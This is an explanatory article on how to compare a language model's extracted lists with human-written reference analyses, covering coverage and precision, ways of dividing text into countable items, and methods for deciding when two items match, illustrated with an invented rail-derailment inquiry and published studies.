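# Comparing LLM Extraction with Human-Written Reference Analyses: Measuring Overlap and Its Limits

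## Comparing a model's extraction with a human-written analysis

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a long document and list what is in it, such as the findings of an inquiry, the legal issues in a judgment, or the number of patients in a clinical trial. Making such lists by hand is slow. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of up to 125 minutes for a single study in a medical literature review. To judge a model's list, evaluators often compare it with one that a human expert made from the same document and measure how much the two overlap. The resulting percentage is then reported as a measure of the model's quality.

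The document is the *source*, the model's list is the *extraction*, and the human-written analysis is the *reference*. An *item* is one countable unit in the extraction or the reference, such as a finding, a legal issue or a data point. Two items *match* when a human or machine judge decides they mean the same thing.

### An invented inquiry report

Suppose two rail-safety experts, A and B, separately read a public inquiry's report on a train derailment and list its main findings. Expert A lists 10 items and expert B lists 12. A model given the same report lists 15. With matching items counted once, the three lists contain 22 different items.

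| Who listed the items | Different items | In A's list | In B's list | In the model's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and the model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B only | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| A and the model only | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| B and the model only | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| A only | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| B only | 3 | – | 3 | – |
| The model only | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| **Total** | **22** | **10** | **12** | **15** |

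The report bears out four of the five items that only the model listed. The model invented the fifth.

If A's list is the reference, the model has six of its 10 items, the four that everyone found plus the two that only the model and A found. Those six items are 60% of A's list but 40% of the model's own 15. Both percentages come from the same matches, so someone could make the model look better or worse by quoting only one of them.

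The 60% is the model's *coverage*, the share of the reference's items that the extraction also contains (many papers call it recall). The 40% is its *precision*, the share of the extraction's items that the reference also contains. "Precision" is a slightly unfortunate word because it suggests that the other 60% of the model's list is wrong. Of the nine items in that 60%, Expert B also listed four, the report supports another four, and the model invented only one.

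It is not always clear from a published overlap figure whose list is the denominator. *Story Ribbons* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising novels and plays, compares a model's lists of characters, themes and events with the study guides SparkNotes and LitCharts for six well-known works, and reports a mean overlap of 73.8% with SparkNotes on themes. The denominator must be the guide's list. The guides concentrate on three to five key themes, while the model often listed more than 30, and 91.3% of all the themes appeared only in the model's list, so far fewer than three quarters of the model's themes can have had a counterpart. The two guides overlapped with each other by only 36.0%, but the denominator there could be either guide's list or both combined. A list of 30 themes also has far more chances to match a guide's five than another short list does, so these figures do not establish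 that the model agreed with each guide better than the guides agreed with each other.

### Fixed fields and open lists

Extracting findings from the inquiry report is *open-ended extraction*. Nobody knows before reading the report how many findings it has, and two careful readers may still disagree afterwards. Much of the published evidence concerns *fixed-field extraction*, in which the evaluators choose beforehand which fields to collect from every source (the year, the country, the sample size), and the model gives a value for each field or reports that the source has none.

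Sulaimanov and colleagues applied a form of this kind, with 22 fields, to 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. This fixed the number of answers to mark at 2,002 before any model was run, so each wrong answer was one identifiable error out of a known total. Even sample size, a seemingly simple field, was difficult. The four models tested, all current in February 2026, gave the expected answer for between 4.4% and 57.1% of articles. A paper can contain several numbers that could be mistaken for its sample size, and the models often had trouble distinguishing the main group of patients from the rest. Newer models may well do better.

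An open list has no known total number of items, and its length can vary widely when experts choose it themselves. In the scientific peer reviews that Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the median human review contained seven separate criticisms, the shortest contained one and the longest 72. Kim and colleagues told their AI reviewers to produce at most five. If each AI criticism can match only one human criticism, five can cover no more than 7% of a list of 72, however good they are.

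The missing total also rules out the usual measure of accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that were right, including correct blanks. An evaluator can count the blanks on a form, but an open list gives no way to count everything the model rightly left out. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point to this difficulty in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, extract material from 10 documents about health and town planning, using two sets of instructions. For each document's author names, year and title, accuracy was 83.3% with one set and 100% with the other. For open-ended items such as the strengths and weaknesses of a policy, it was 9.6% and 15.8%. Their human reviewer had extracted 206 relevant passages on those items; the model found 26 or 47, depending on the instructions.

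Such a gap sometimes comes from missing input rather than the model's poor judgement. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used a model to find out whether research papers had checked automated grading of text against human grading. The model agreed with human readers on that yes-or-no question for 88.9% of a sample of 90 papers. When the task was to list every individual comparison the papers reported, human readers found an average of 13.86 per paper and the model found 4.31. Yang and colleagues blame the software that converted the PDFs to plain text, which lost most of the contents of the tables before the model received them. The model could still answer the yes-or-no question because a single sentence in the remaining text is enough to answer it.

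Open lists are hard to score even with perfect input, because an item can be acceptable without matching the reference. Qualitative researchers meet this problem when they code interviews, or label passages by theme. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, GPT-4o received 49 human-written codes and decided whether each applied to each of 48 excerpts. It agreed with the human coders on 96% of these 2,352 decisions. The same study also had GPT-4 devise its own codes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) summarises that result as 31% matching human codes, 42% not reasonable, and 26% reasonable alternatives. Filling in a form leaves no room for reasonable alternatives, but they might make up a quarter of an open list, and a plain overlap figure counts them as misses.

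### Where the reference comes from

Evaluators get their references in roughly three ways, and practical reasons tend to decide which.

Researchers can pay experts, or persuade colleagues, to write a reference analysis for the comparison. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a team led from the University of the Witwatersrand recruited seven specialists to read 24 papers on whether a particular virus causes breast cancer. Three of them answered each paper's questions, some by ticking boxes and some in free text, without seeing the models' answers. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) likewise relies on two tax-law experts, who annotated 50 Italian court judgments for the study. When the annotation is made for the test, the experts and the model answer the same questions, and several experts can answer independently, which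 shows how far the experts agree with one another. But annotation takes specialists' time, so the samples are small and few experts answer each question. In the virus study, a single trainee answered the questions that the team considered objective.

A cheaper option is to use analyses that experts have already written for another purpose, such as a lawyer's analysis of a case, a civil servant's summary of public comments, or a referee's report on a manuscript. Kim and colleagues used the published peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Because the referees weren't writing for a benchmark, their reviews are a realistic sample of what experts produce at work, but nobody asked them to be complete. One AI reviewer recovered only 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, but another human reviewer recovered only 25.8%.

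In practice, the reference is not always independent of the extraction. The British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (2025) tests a system that sorts the public's responses to government proposals. It assesses generating themes separately from assigning responses to a given list of themes, which is sensible given the gaps described above. One part of the evaluation compares the tool with human analysis in a blind design. Another uses a live pilot in which reviewers saw the tool's analysis and amended it, and the amended version then served as the reference. Reviewers who are short of time may keep a passable theme that they would not have thought of themselves, so agreement in the pilot probably overstates the tool's performance somewhat.

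The easiest references to obtain are commercial summaries, such as the study guides in *Story Ribbons*. A famous book often has several, with ready-made lists of characters and themes. But their publishers aim to help students get through a course, not to be complete. In *Comparing Human and AI Literary Summaries*, Bago compared three summaries of a Croatian children's novel from websites for school pupils with three by ChatGPT. The items compared were single words. On a scale from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1 (identical vocabulary), pairs of human summaries scored between 0.41 and 0.61, and pairs of one human and one ChatGPT summary scored between 0.21 and 0.33. These scores tell us something about style but little about whether ChatGPT captured the plot, since two summaries can recount the same events in different words.

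The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Sulaimanov and colleagues started with data that three reviewers had extracted for an earlier published review. Because they knew their scoring would penalize small inconsistencies, they had two reviewers go through all of the data again, with a third to settle disputes.

### Why the published percentages differ so much

Published accuracy figures for LLM extraction vary widely. *Performance of Large Language Model Clinical Data Extraction by Data Domain* (Peatman, Lang and Hardy, 2025) is a rapid review, a quicker and less exhaustive kind of systematic review, of studies in which an LLM extracted data from clinical publications. Of the 31 records it included, 25 used GPT-4 and 15 gave results by type of data. Reported accuracy ranged from 17.0% to 100% even for study characteristics and design, which one would expect to be easy to extract.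 The range was 9.1% to 100% for patient characteristics, 36.0% to 100% for treatment, and 30.0% to 100% for outcomes.

Some of this spread is surely real. Peatman and colleagues list source format, prompting effort, publication language and the amount of human help among the factors that affected accuracy. But the records also differed in their metrics, their reference standards and what they counted as a failed extraction, so the pooled ranges cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models' extractions and how much from the scoring. Any such figure depends on four choices: the items, the matching rule, the formula and the reference. For each choice, there is a study that suggests how much it can change the result.

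The score also depends on which items are counted. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Cichewicz, Sauca and Kallmes had two tools extract treatment results from five lung-cancer trials. Of the data that the tools returned, 79.6% were correct for a specialised product and 68.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Also counting the rows that the tools had left out lowered the scores to 39.3% and 19.4%. All three authors work for the company that sells the specialised product, so their ranking of the tools deserves some caution. The drop is less likely to reflect this conflict of interest, because the company's own product scored lower too.

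Matching rules can distort scores even more. One of the 22 fields in the brain-imaging study was the main performance figure reported in each article. When Sulaimanov and colleagues accepted only exact matches, all four models scored 0% on this field. When they accepted answers with the same meaning, so that a decimal could match a percentage, the models had the right figure in 89.0% to 97.8% of articles.

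*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (2026) compares the coding of three LLM tools with that of an expert panel. The tools and the panel agreed on 93.5% of decisions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most codes do not apply to most passages, so two coders who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree, regardless of how well they understood the text. Two human analysts had nearly the same results, with 92.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.34, so the low kappa does not show that the models did worse than people.

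In *OpenExtract*, Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) had two researchers fill in 15 fields for each of 10 papers on digital health and concluded that many of the questions had "no single ground truth". They therefore credited a model with any answer that either researcher had given, and counted an omission only where both researchers had given an answer that the model missed. Their best models reached about 0.8 on both precision and coverage under this rule. The rule is defensible but generous, because an answer that only one researcher gave could raise a model's score but never lower it.

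## Dividing a text into countable items

Suppose expert A's list includes the sentence "The operator skipped its track inspections in January, February, March and April." That could be one item about skipped inspections or four items, one for each month. Calling an item "one countable unit" doesn't determine how big a unit is, so counting items first requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins.

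The rule can change the score a lot, even when the wording of both lists stays the same. In the derailment example, the model has six of A's 10 items, a coverage of 60%. Suppose the skipped inspections are one of the six, and the model's list also names all four months. If an evaluator counts each month separately, one matched item becomes four, and coverage rises to 9 of 13, or 69%. If the evaluator instead keeps the inspections as one item but splits a finding that the model missed, "The driver, the guard, the signaller and the controller lacked emergency training", into one item for each job, coverage falls to 6 of 13, or 46%.

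Splitting an item into *k* parts adds *k* − 1 to the reference's total. It adds the same number to the matches if the model has every part, and nothing if the model missed the whole item. Splitting changes coverage most when the list is short. With 60 matches out of 100, the same two splits would give 61% and 58%. If the model has only some of the parts, splitting also allows partial credit instead of all or nothing. If the model had named only two of the four months, coverage would be 60% with A's unsplit item counted as a match and 50% with it counted as a miss. Counting by month would give 7 of 13, or 54%.

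### Four ways to divide one sentence

Researchers who tested automatic summarisers faced this problem long before chatbots, and most of the schemes in use today are based on theirs. The table applies four of these schemes to one sentence. The factoid row is a published example. The other rows follow each scheme's rules, though another annotator might fill them in differently.

| Type of item | What "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" becomes | Items |
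|---|---|---|
| Factoid | Someone arrested a suspect; the police did it; the suspect is white; the suspect is Dutch; the suspect is male | 5 |
| Summary content unit | The police arrested a man; the man is white and Dutch | 1 to 3, depending on the other summaries |
| Atomic content unit | The police arrested a man; the man is white; the man is Dutch | 3 |
| Question-answer unit | Who arrested someone? The police. Whom did they arrest? A white Dutch man. | 2 |

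*Examining the consensus between human summaries* (van Halteren and Teufel, 2003) introduced *factoids* in an experiment with 50 summaries of one BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Pieces of information that always occur together in the summaries count as one factoid. "Dutch" and "male" are separate factoids only because at least one summary included one without the other. A factoid can therefore be as large as a sentence (Fortuyn's wish to become prime minister was one) or smaller than a word ("gunman" contains two).

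This spares the annotator from guessing at the smallest units of meaning, but the count now depends on what else is in the collection. In a follow-up, *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, Teufel and van Halteren found that the average sentence grew from one factoid to more than four as they added summaries. If a model's list joins the collection, a distinction that only the model makes can split an item in the expert's reference, so the reference's length depends on the list being graded. Fixing the factoids beforehand avoids this, but some of the model's content may then have no matching factoid. This happened when Teufel and van Halteren applied a finished list to 16 machine summaries, one of which reported a fictitious invasion of Saudi Arabia.

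A year after the Fortuyn experiment, Nenkova and Passonneau proposed *summary content units* in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. Annotators identify content, no longer than a clause, that several summaries share, and label it in plain language. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. If another summary says only "Police arrested a man", the arrest becomes one unit and "white Dutch" becomes one or two more. If no other summary mentions the arrest, the whole sentence is a single unit, because Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, divide content that appears in only one summary by clause and no further. They note that widely shared units tend to be smaller than rare ones. By the arithmetic above, dividing shared content more finely than the rest makes the summaries appear to overlap more than a uniform division would.

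*Atomic content units* need only one reference. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) start with the main information in a sentence's main clause, then write a unit for each further fact, repeating as little of the main clause as possible. They have rules for quotations and superfluous adjectives, but they concede in a footnote that "it can be impossible to provide a practical definition" of an atomic fact, and they wrote all the units themselves. They argue that any remaining subjectivity is harmless because every summariser is scored against the same units. That is probably right over hundreds of documents, but on a single document, splitting an item favours whichever system includes it. The argument also doesn't address how subjectivity affects the percentage itself.

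In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tied items to grammar to try to spare annotators from deciding what counts as one item. Software finds the verbs, and an annotator writes questions and answers about each verb, such as who did it and to whom. This is the most systematic of the four rules, but it misses some details. It has no separate question for adjectives, so "white" and "Dutch" cannot be counted separately. A phrase without a verb yields no items, and Zhang and colleagues had to write some by hand for headlines such as "Lewis Hamilton over half-a-second clear of team-mate Nico Rosberg". Experts' lists contain many phrases without verbs, such as "Poor track maintenance".

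QAPyramid also shows how much scores can change with the rule for dividing a text. On the same news summaries, references had an average of 17 question-answer units and 11 atomic content units. The summariser BART covered 51% of the question-answer units and 37% of the atomic content units, and four other systems scored between 10 and 15 points higher on question-answer units. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to more lenient matching and to some information earning credit twice, so finer division doesn't explain all of it. The order of the five systems barely changed, so rankings may be comparable between studies that use different items, but percentages are not.

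### Whether people divide a text alike

People agree less when they draw up a list of items than when they use one. Teufel and van Halteren tested both tasks on 20 summaries of an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.70 when each defined the factoids alone, and 0.87 when they marked which factoids from an agreed list each summary contained. Many disagreements over the list were slips, and kappa rose to 0.81 once the annotators had seen where they differed. Other disagreements were about how finely to divide the content. For example, one annotator wrote one factoid for Iraq's promise to leave "soon" or when the situation stabilised, and the other wrote two.

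Nenkova and Passonneau, who invented the scheme, each divided the same four summaries and reached 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. For three of the summaries, the two divisions gave scores within 0.03 of each other, but the fourth scored 0.82 under one division and 0.74 under the other. They treat gaps of less than 0.06 as too small to matter, so the choice of annotator mattered for one summary in four.

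Detailed guidelines do not seem to eliminate disagreement. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) revised theirs several times for *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, but agreement on German administrative documents still varied widely between two people, between people and models, and between models. Conditions and lists joined by "and" were especially hard to divide. Their poster illustrates the difficulty of counting facts with the sentence "The dog was brown and very tall". Only three documents had two human annotators, and the models, from GPT-3.5 to Mixtral, are long out of date, so the study is more convincing as a list of difficulties than as a measurement of agreement.

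Annotators can agree on how many items a text contains and still disagree on what the items are. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators found the same number of claims in 93% of the sentences they shared. But their agreement (alpha) was only about 0.65 on what each claim was about, and 0.46 on the predicate, roughly what the claim said about it. Often one annotator named a method and another named the method with all its components.

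Some of the higher agreement figures are for easier tasks than writing a list of items from scratch. The alpha of 0.75 that Liu and colleagues report for atomic content units measures agreement on whether given units appear in a summary. In QAPyramid, two checkers agreed 90.7% of the time on questions that a third person had already written. For *VISTA* (2025), annotators divided chatbot replies into claims, starting from a machine-made list that they could edit. On average, 75% of the claims listed by either of two annotators were listed by both. Annotators who marked claims in Portuguese news articles for *ClaimPT* (2026) reached 34% on a similar measure. They also had to decide which statements were claims, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but VISTA's shared starting list surely accounts for some of the difference.

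The least settled question is how to divide content that the reference lacks. When volunteers scored machine summaries with Nenkova and colleagues' method, many reported that they did not know how to divide material that matched nothing in the human summaries. The way this material is divided affects precision but not coverage. In the derailment example, dividing the nine model items missing from A's list more finely would lower the model's precision, even if all nine were true.

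### Items written by language models

Dividing text by hand is slow, so most evaluators now have a model do it. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then a leading model, could replace human annotators. People rated GPT-4's units about as highly as human-written ones. Nawrath and colleagues then scored summaries automatically with each kind of unit, and with whole sentences as a crude alternative, and correlated the results with human scores.

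For individual summaries in a collection of very short ones, human units reached 0.70, GPT-4's units 0.58 and whole sentences 0.37. In a collection of much longer summaries, the figures were 0.76, 0.71 and 0.73, so careful division gained almost nothing. It also gained little for ranking whole systems, where even sentences reached at least 0.93. The comparison favored the human units, because the human scores were based on them and the automatic matcher had been trained on units of the same kind. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the errors of a crude division tend to cancel out over a long text or many documents, but not in a two-sentence summary. An expert's list of 10 short findings is probably closer to the two-sentence case.

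Even with newer models, researchers still have to choose how large an item should be. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) compare three methods on a short passage stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people excluding overseas departments. One method divides this into four items, counting the year and the exclusion separately, while another divides it into two. TriQua, their own method, also produces two items but attaches the year and the exclusion to the population as *qualifiers*, which it scores separately. When all three methods used the same 2026 model, their accuracy scores for 157 biographies correlated with human scores at 0.88 or 0.89, so the choice of method hardly affected which biographies were rated more accurate. Biographies are easy to divide, though, because most of their sentences state separate facts about one person.

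How a model divides a text depends on its instructions. An example in the prompt for *CLATTER* (2025) divides a caption about a blue motorcycle parked by "paint chipped doors" into five facts, including "the doors are paint". The prompt for *PACE* (2026) guards against this by defining an atomic fact as something worth storing by itself, "not as the shortest possible text fragment". That rule is sensible for a database, but someone evaluating extractions might instead ask whether a reader would notice if the item were missing. This test is harder to put in a prompt, and its result depends on the reader.

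People also agree less when identifying what a division left out than when judging what it includes. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators checked lists of claims that a model had drawn from short passages. Their ratings of the claims correlated at 0.74, while their counts of missing claims correlated at 0.58.

### What a list loses

Suppose the inquiry concludes that the train derailed because the rail had cracked and the train was going too fast, and that neither alone would have been enough. Dividing this by cause gives "The crack derailed the train" and "The speed derailed the train", which are both false. Dividing it into plain facts (the train derailed, the rail had cracked, the train was going too fast) keeps everything true but drops the explanation, so a model gets full coverage even if it lists the three facts pages apart. Keeping the conclusion whole preserves its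 meaning, but a judge has to decide whether a model that reports only the crack has found it.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in 451 facts that an existing tool had extracted from answers by two 2024 models. The average answer yielded 24.5 facts and lost 1.24 links of time, cause or condition between statements. Losing even about one link per 20 facts can matter, because a short answer may contain only a few such links and an explanation tends to depend on them.

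Extraction handles caveats less well. In the same sample, 12.7% of the extracted facts were incomplete, and about half of those were missing a condition. For example, the tool extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" from an answer that said this could happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. Making the condition a separate item doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that gives only the forecast would mislead its reader and still match one of the two items. *TriQua*'s qualifiers keep the condition attached to the claim, which helps a judge see what is missing but doesn't change the score.

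Another remedy is to label each item with the kind of statement it came from. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026) divides 652 statements from health videos into 1,191 claims and labels each as causal or conditional, hedged or absolute, and so on. The labels preserve much of the information, but they can't fix a bad rewording. In one example, a speaker explains that testosterone therapy requires blood tests and adds, "If you qualify, you might notice better mood." This becomes the claim "Qualifying for TRT can lead to a better mood", labeled "causal" and "hedged". The claim keeps the hedge but attributes the better mood to qualifying for the treatment rather than receiving it.

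Dividing a text into items loses the most information when the text is an argument. Suppose the inquiry argues that the accident was avoidable because the operator knew about the crack in March, its own rules required a speed limit over any known crack, it set none, and the train would have stayed on the track at the lower speed. The four premises and the conclusion make five items. A model that leaves out the last premise still covers 80% of the items, although the argument fails without it. A model that leaves out the conclusion also gets 80%. A third model could list all five in random order, without indicating that any of them supports another, and get 100%.

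Judging the parts of a text correctly does not guarantee judging the whole correctly. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) studies reasoning in which new information can strengthen or weaken a conclusion without settling it. The paper splits conclusions into parts and compares the new information's effect on each part with its effect on the whole. The effects on the parts helped predict the effect on the whole, but the relationship was more complicated than in ordinary inference, where a conclusion follows only if all its parts do.

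An evaluator can write the connections down as extra items, as VeriFact does with the links it recovers. But an item such as "The missing speed limit made the accident avoidable" repeats two of the others, so a model that overlooked the missing speed limit loses credit twice. Nenkova and Passonneau treated their units as independent and acknowledged that the scores ignore their order and their dependence on one another. Ignoring these matters little when the reference was already a list, such as an inquiry's numbered recommendations, but much more when it is a lawyer's analysis of a judgment. Anyone can find the facts in the judgment, and the lawyer's contribution is largely to show how they bear on one another.

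## Deciding when two items match

Suppose expert A's list includes the finding "The driver warned the operator about the cracked rail." The model's list is unlikely to contain that exact sentence, so an evaluator needs a rule for deciding which of its items have the same meaning. Under a strict rule, two items match if, given the source, they must be either both true or both false. Of the six possible model items below, only the first meets that standard.

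| Relation to A's item | The model's item |
|---|---|
| Match | The driver told the company that the track had a fracture. |
| Same topic | The cracked rail was 30 years old. |
| Same words | The operator warned the driver about the cracked rail. |
| Implied by A's item | Someone warned the operator about the cracked rail. |
| Partial agreement | The driver warned the signaller about the cracked rail. |
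| Contradiction | The driver never warned the operator about the cracked rail. |

The implied item is debatable because it leaves out who warned the operator, though the warning itself may be all that matters. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) counts two clauses as overlapping even if one is more specific, as long as the extra detail doesn't change what they share. By that rule, "Someone warned the operator" matches A's item. An evaluator measuring coverage might want a one-way rule that accepts model items more specific than A's but not vaguer ones, because a vaguer item loses part of A's finding.

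Contradictions can be hard to identify. One of Hossain and Karmaker's examples pairs a statement that a policy would reduce household costs with an admission that it could increase costs for some households. Both could be true if most households save money and a few lose it. Even when a contradiction is clear, a plain overlap figure doesn't distinguish it from an omission. If the model's list contains "The driver never warned the operator", A's finding counts as missed, just as it would if the model had left the subject out.

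### Comparing the words

The simplest method is *exact match after normalisation*. Software converts both items to lower case, strips the punctuation, replaces known variants with a standard form and checks whether the results are identical. It rejects all six items above, and its only error is rejecting the one real match.

Exact matching suits names and values better than findings. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected published experiments on cold spraying, which makes or repairs metal parts by firing powder at them. One aluminium powder appeared as "AA 6061", "Al 6061" and "6061 Al", among other names, and one stainless steel had 19 names. Standardising the names of the main powders reduced 680 names to 211. Even this took some expertise, because "Grade 5 titanium" and "TC4" are the same alloy, while Grade 23, a purer version with nearly the same name, has to stay separate.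 An inquiry's findings can be worded in too many ways to list in a table of variants.

Another family of methods gives credit for shared sequences of words. The best known is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for scoring summaries. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n*, the score is

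ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

This is the harmonic mean of *L*/*m* and *L*/*n*, the fractions of each text that the common sequence covers. A's item has 9 words and the matching item has 11. Their longest common sequence is "the driver the the", which has 4 words, so the score is 8/20, or 0.40.

| Relation to A's item | ROUGE-L | Does A's item imply it? | Does it imply A's item? |
|---|---|---|---|
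| Match | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Same topic | 0.38 | No | No |
| Same words | 0.78 | No | No |
| Implied by A's item | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| Partial agreement | 0.89 | No | No |
| Contradiction | 0.95 | No, contradicts it | No, contradicts it |

The contradiction gets the highest score because it adds only the word "never" to A's sentence. The real match scores only slightly higher than a remark about the rail's age. Hossain and Karmaker accept a pair when ROUGE-L exceeds 0.6, a threshold that would accept the last four items here and reject the match. The threshold is more defensible in their study, where models had to copy clauses word for word, so a correct answer would share its wording with the answer key. When experts and models write findings in their own words, matching findings have much less wording in common for ROUGE to measure.

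### Comparing the meaning

An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Evaluators usually treat two embeddings as arrows and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. They accept a match if the cosine is above some threshold. This should help with the matching item, since "fracture" and "crack" occur in similar contexts.

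Two sentences with opposite meanings can get a high similarity score because embeddings handle negation badly, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that the scores mainly reflect topic, and "The horse is white" has the same topic as "The horse is not white". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two almost identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

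Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check meant to detect when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. The check flagged any rewrite whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60, and it caught none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", in otherwise identical instructions, scored 0.96. Raising the threshold would hardly have helped, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, while the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The check did even worse than it did on negation when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, and an expert's findings are full of quantities and words like "must" and "should".

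The underlying problem is that people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by changing nearly all of them. In Frias's material, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original (counting each different word in the pair once), and full paraphrases about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same share of words in common, the two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well, but the best threshold changed with that share, so no single threshold worked throughout. In the same tests, a popular software component for grading answers, which uses a threshold of 0.8, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. The test sets are small and come mostly from one project, so the exact rates may differ for other texts.

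*Entailment models* address the problem more directly, by classifying whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Run in both directions, a perfect one would give the answers in the last two columns of the table. The evaluator could then accept only pairs with two yeses, or also those where the LLM's item implies A's. Real entailment models are less dependable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the one that Frias tried scored 0.83 on one set of rewrites and 0.53 on another set produced in a separate session. The second set had only 40 rewrites, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. This was a small test of a single model, but it is a reason to try an entailment model on pairs from one's own lists before relying on it.

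Most evaluators now use an *LLM judge*, a language model that follows an instruction to decide whether two items match. A current model would very probably handle all six items above if the instruction specified how to treat implied and partial matches. If the instruction is only to decide whether the items "match", the judge has to supply its own rule, which may vary between comparisons.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

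Two items can match even if both are false. If expert A misread the report and the model made the same mistake, the judge should record a match, because its job is to compare the items, not to check whether they are true. LLM judges sometimes confuse these two tasks.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on general-knowledge and science questions by replacing the reference answer with a wrong one. For a question asking who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell. The judge was told to grade against the reference, so it should have accepted an answer naming Bing Russell, but it reasoned that the correct answer was Shere Khan and marked the answer incorrect.

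When the reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that agreed with the new reference in one set of questions and 14.0% in a set of science questions. It had accepted about 95% with the original references. Some judges also wrongly accepted true answers that disagreed with the new reference. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, did so for 77% of the science questions.

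Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut its accuracy loss on the science questions from 49 percentage points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, apparently because the reasoning gave it more chances to recall the true answer. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set, so the best current judges may largely avoid the problem, but many evaluators use smaller, cheaper models.

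Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, and experts rarely write a reference answer as odd as "Bing Russell". When the wrong reference was plausible, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points. The losses also tended to be smaller for fast-changing facts, about which a judge probably has weaker beliefs. Judging matches should therefore be safer for an inquiry into an obscure derailment than for a famous novel or a textbook question in medicine. It would probably also help to ask the judge whether two items mean the same thing, without labelling either as a reference or an answer.

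### Pairing up two lists

A's 10 items and the model's 15 form 150 possible pairs. Hossain and Karmaker's results suggest that judging pairs one at a time is a much easier task for the judge than identifying the shared items when both lists are in one prompt.

One study gave models two accounts of the same subject, such as two news articles or two reviews of a paper, and set three tasks. In the first, the model saw one clause from each account and decided whether they overlapped. In the second, it saw the relevant clauses from both accounts and had to pair those that overlapped. In the third, it had to find the overlapping clauses in the full texts. The study repeated these tasks for conflicting clauses. Scores are F1, which combines precision and coverage, on a scale of 0 to 100.

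| Model | Overlap: judge a pair | Overlap: find the pairs | Overlap: full texts | Conflict: judge a pair | Conflict: find the pairs | Conflict: full texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.8 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 87.3 | 74.9 | 48.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.3 | 71.1 | 44.6 | 86.5 | 79.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.6 | 62.2 | 40.7 | 75.1 | 46.5 | 18.5 |

Finding the pairs among given clauses is the task most like comparing two finished lists, and even the best model lost nearly 20 points there on overlap. The models tested were fairly small open ones, and larger ones would presumably do better. The answer key also came from language models, although the three people who checked a sample agreed with 83% to 96% of it, depending on the relation. The gap is still wide enough to justify asking 150 separate questions, which take little compute for lists of this length.

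For longer lists, embeddings are useful for shortlisting possible matches. Hossain and Karmaker used them to find the five sentences in one account most similar to a given sentence in the other. The shortlist included the overlapping sentence 92% of the time, compared with 63% when only the most similar sentence was kept. With five candidates for each of A's items, the judge would have 50 pairs to consider instead of 150, but the shortlist would omit perhaps one match in 13.

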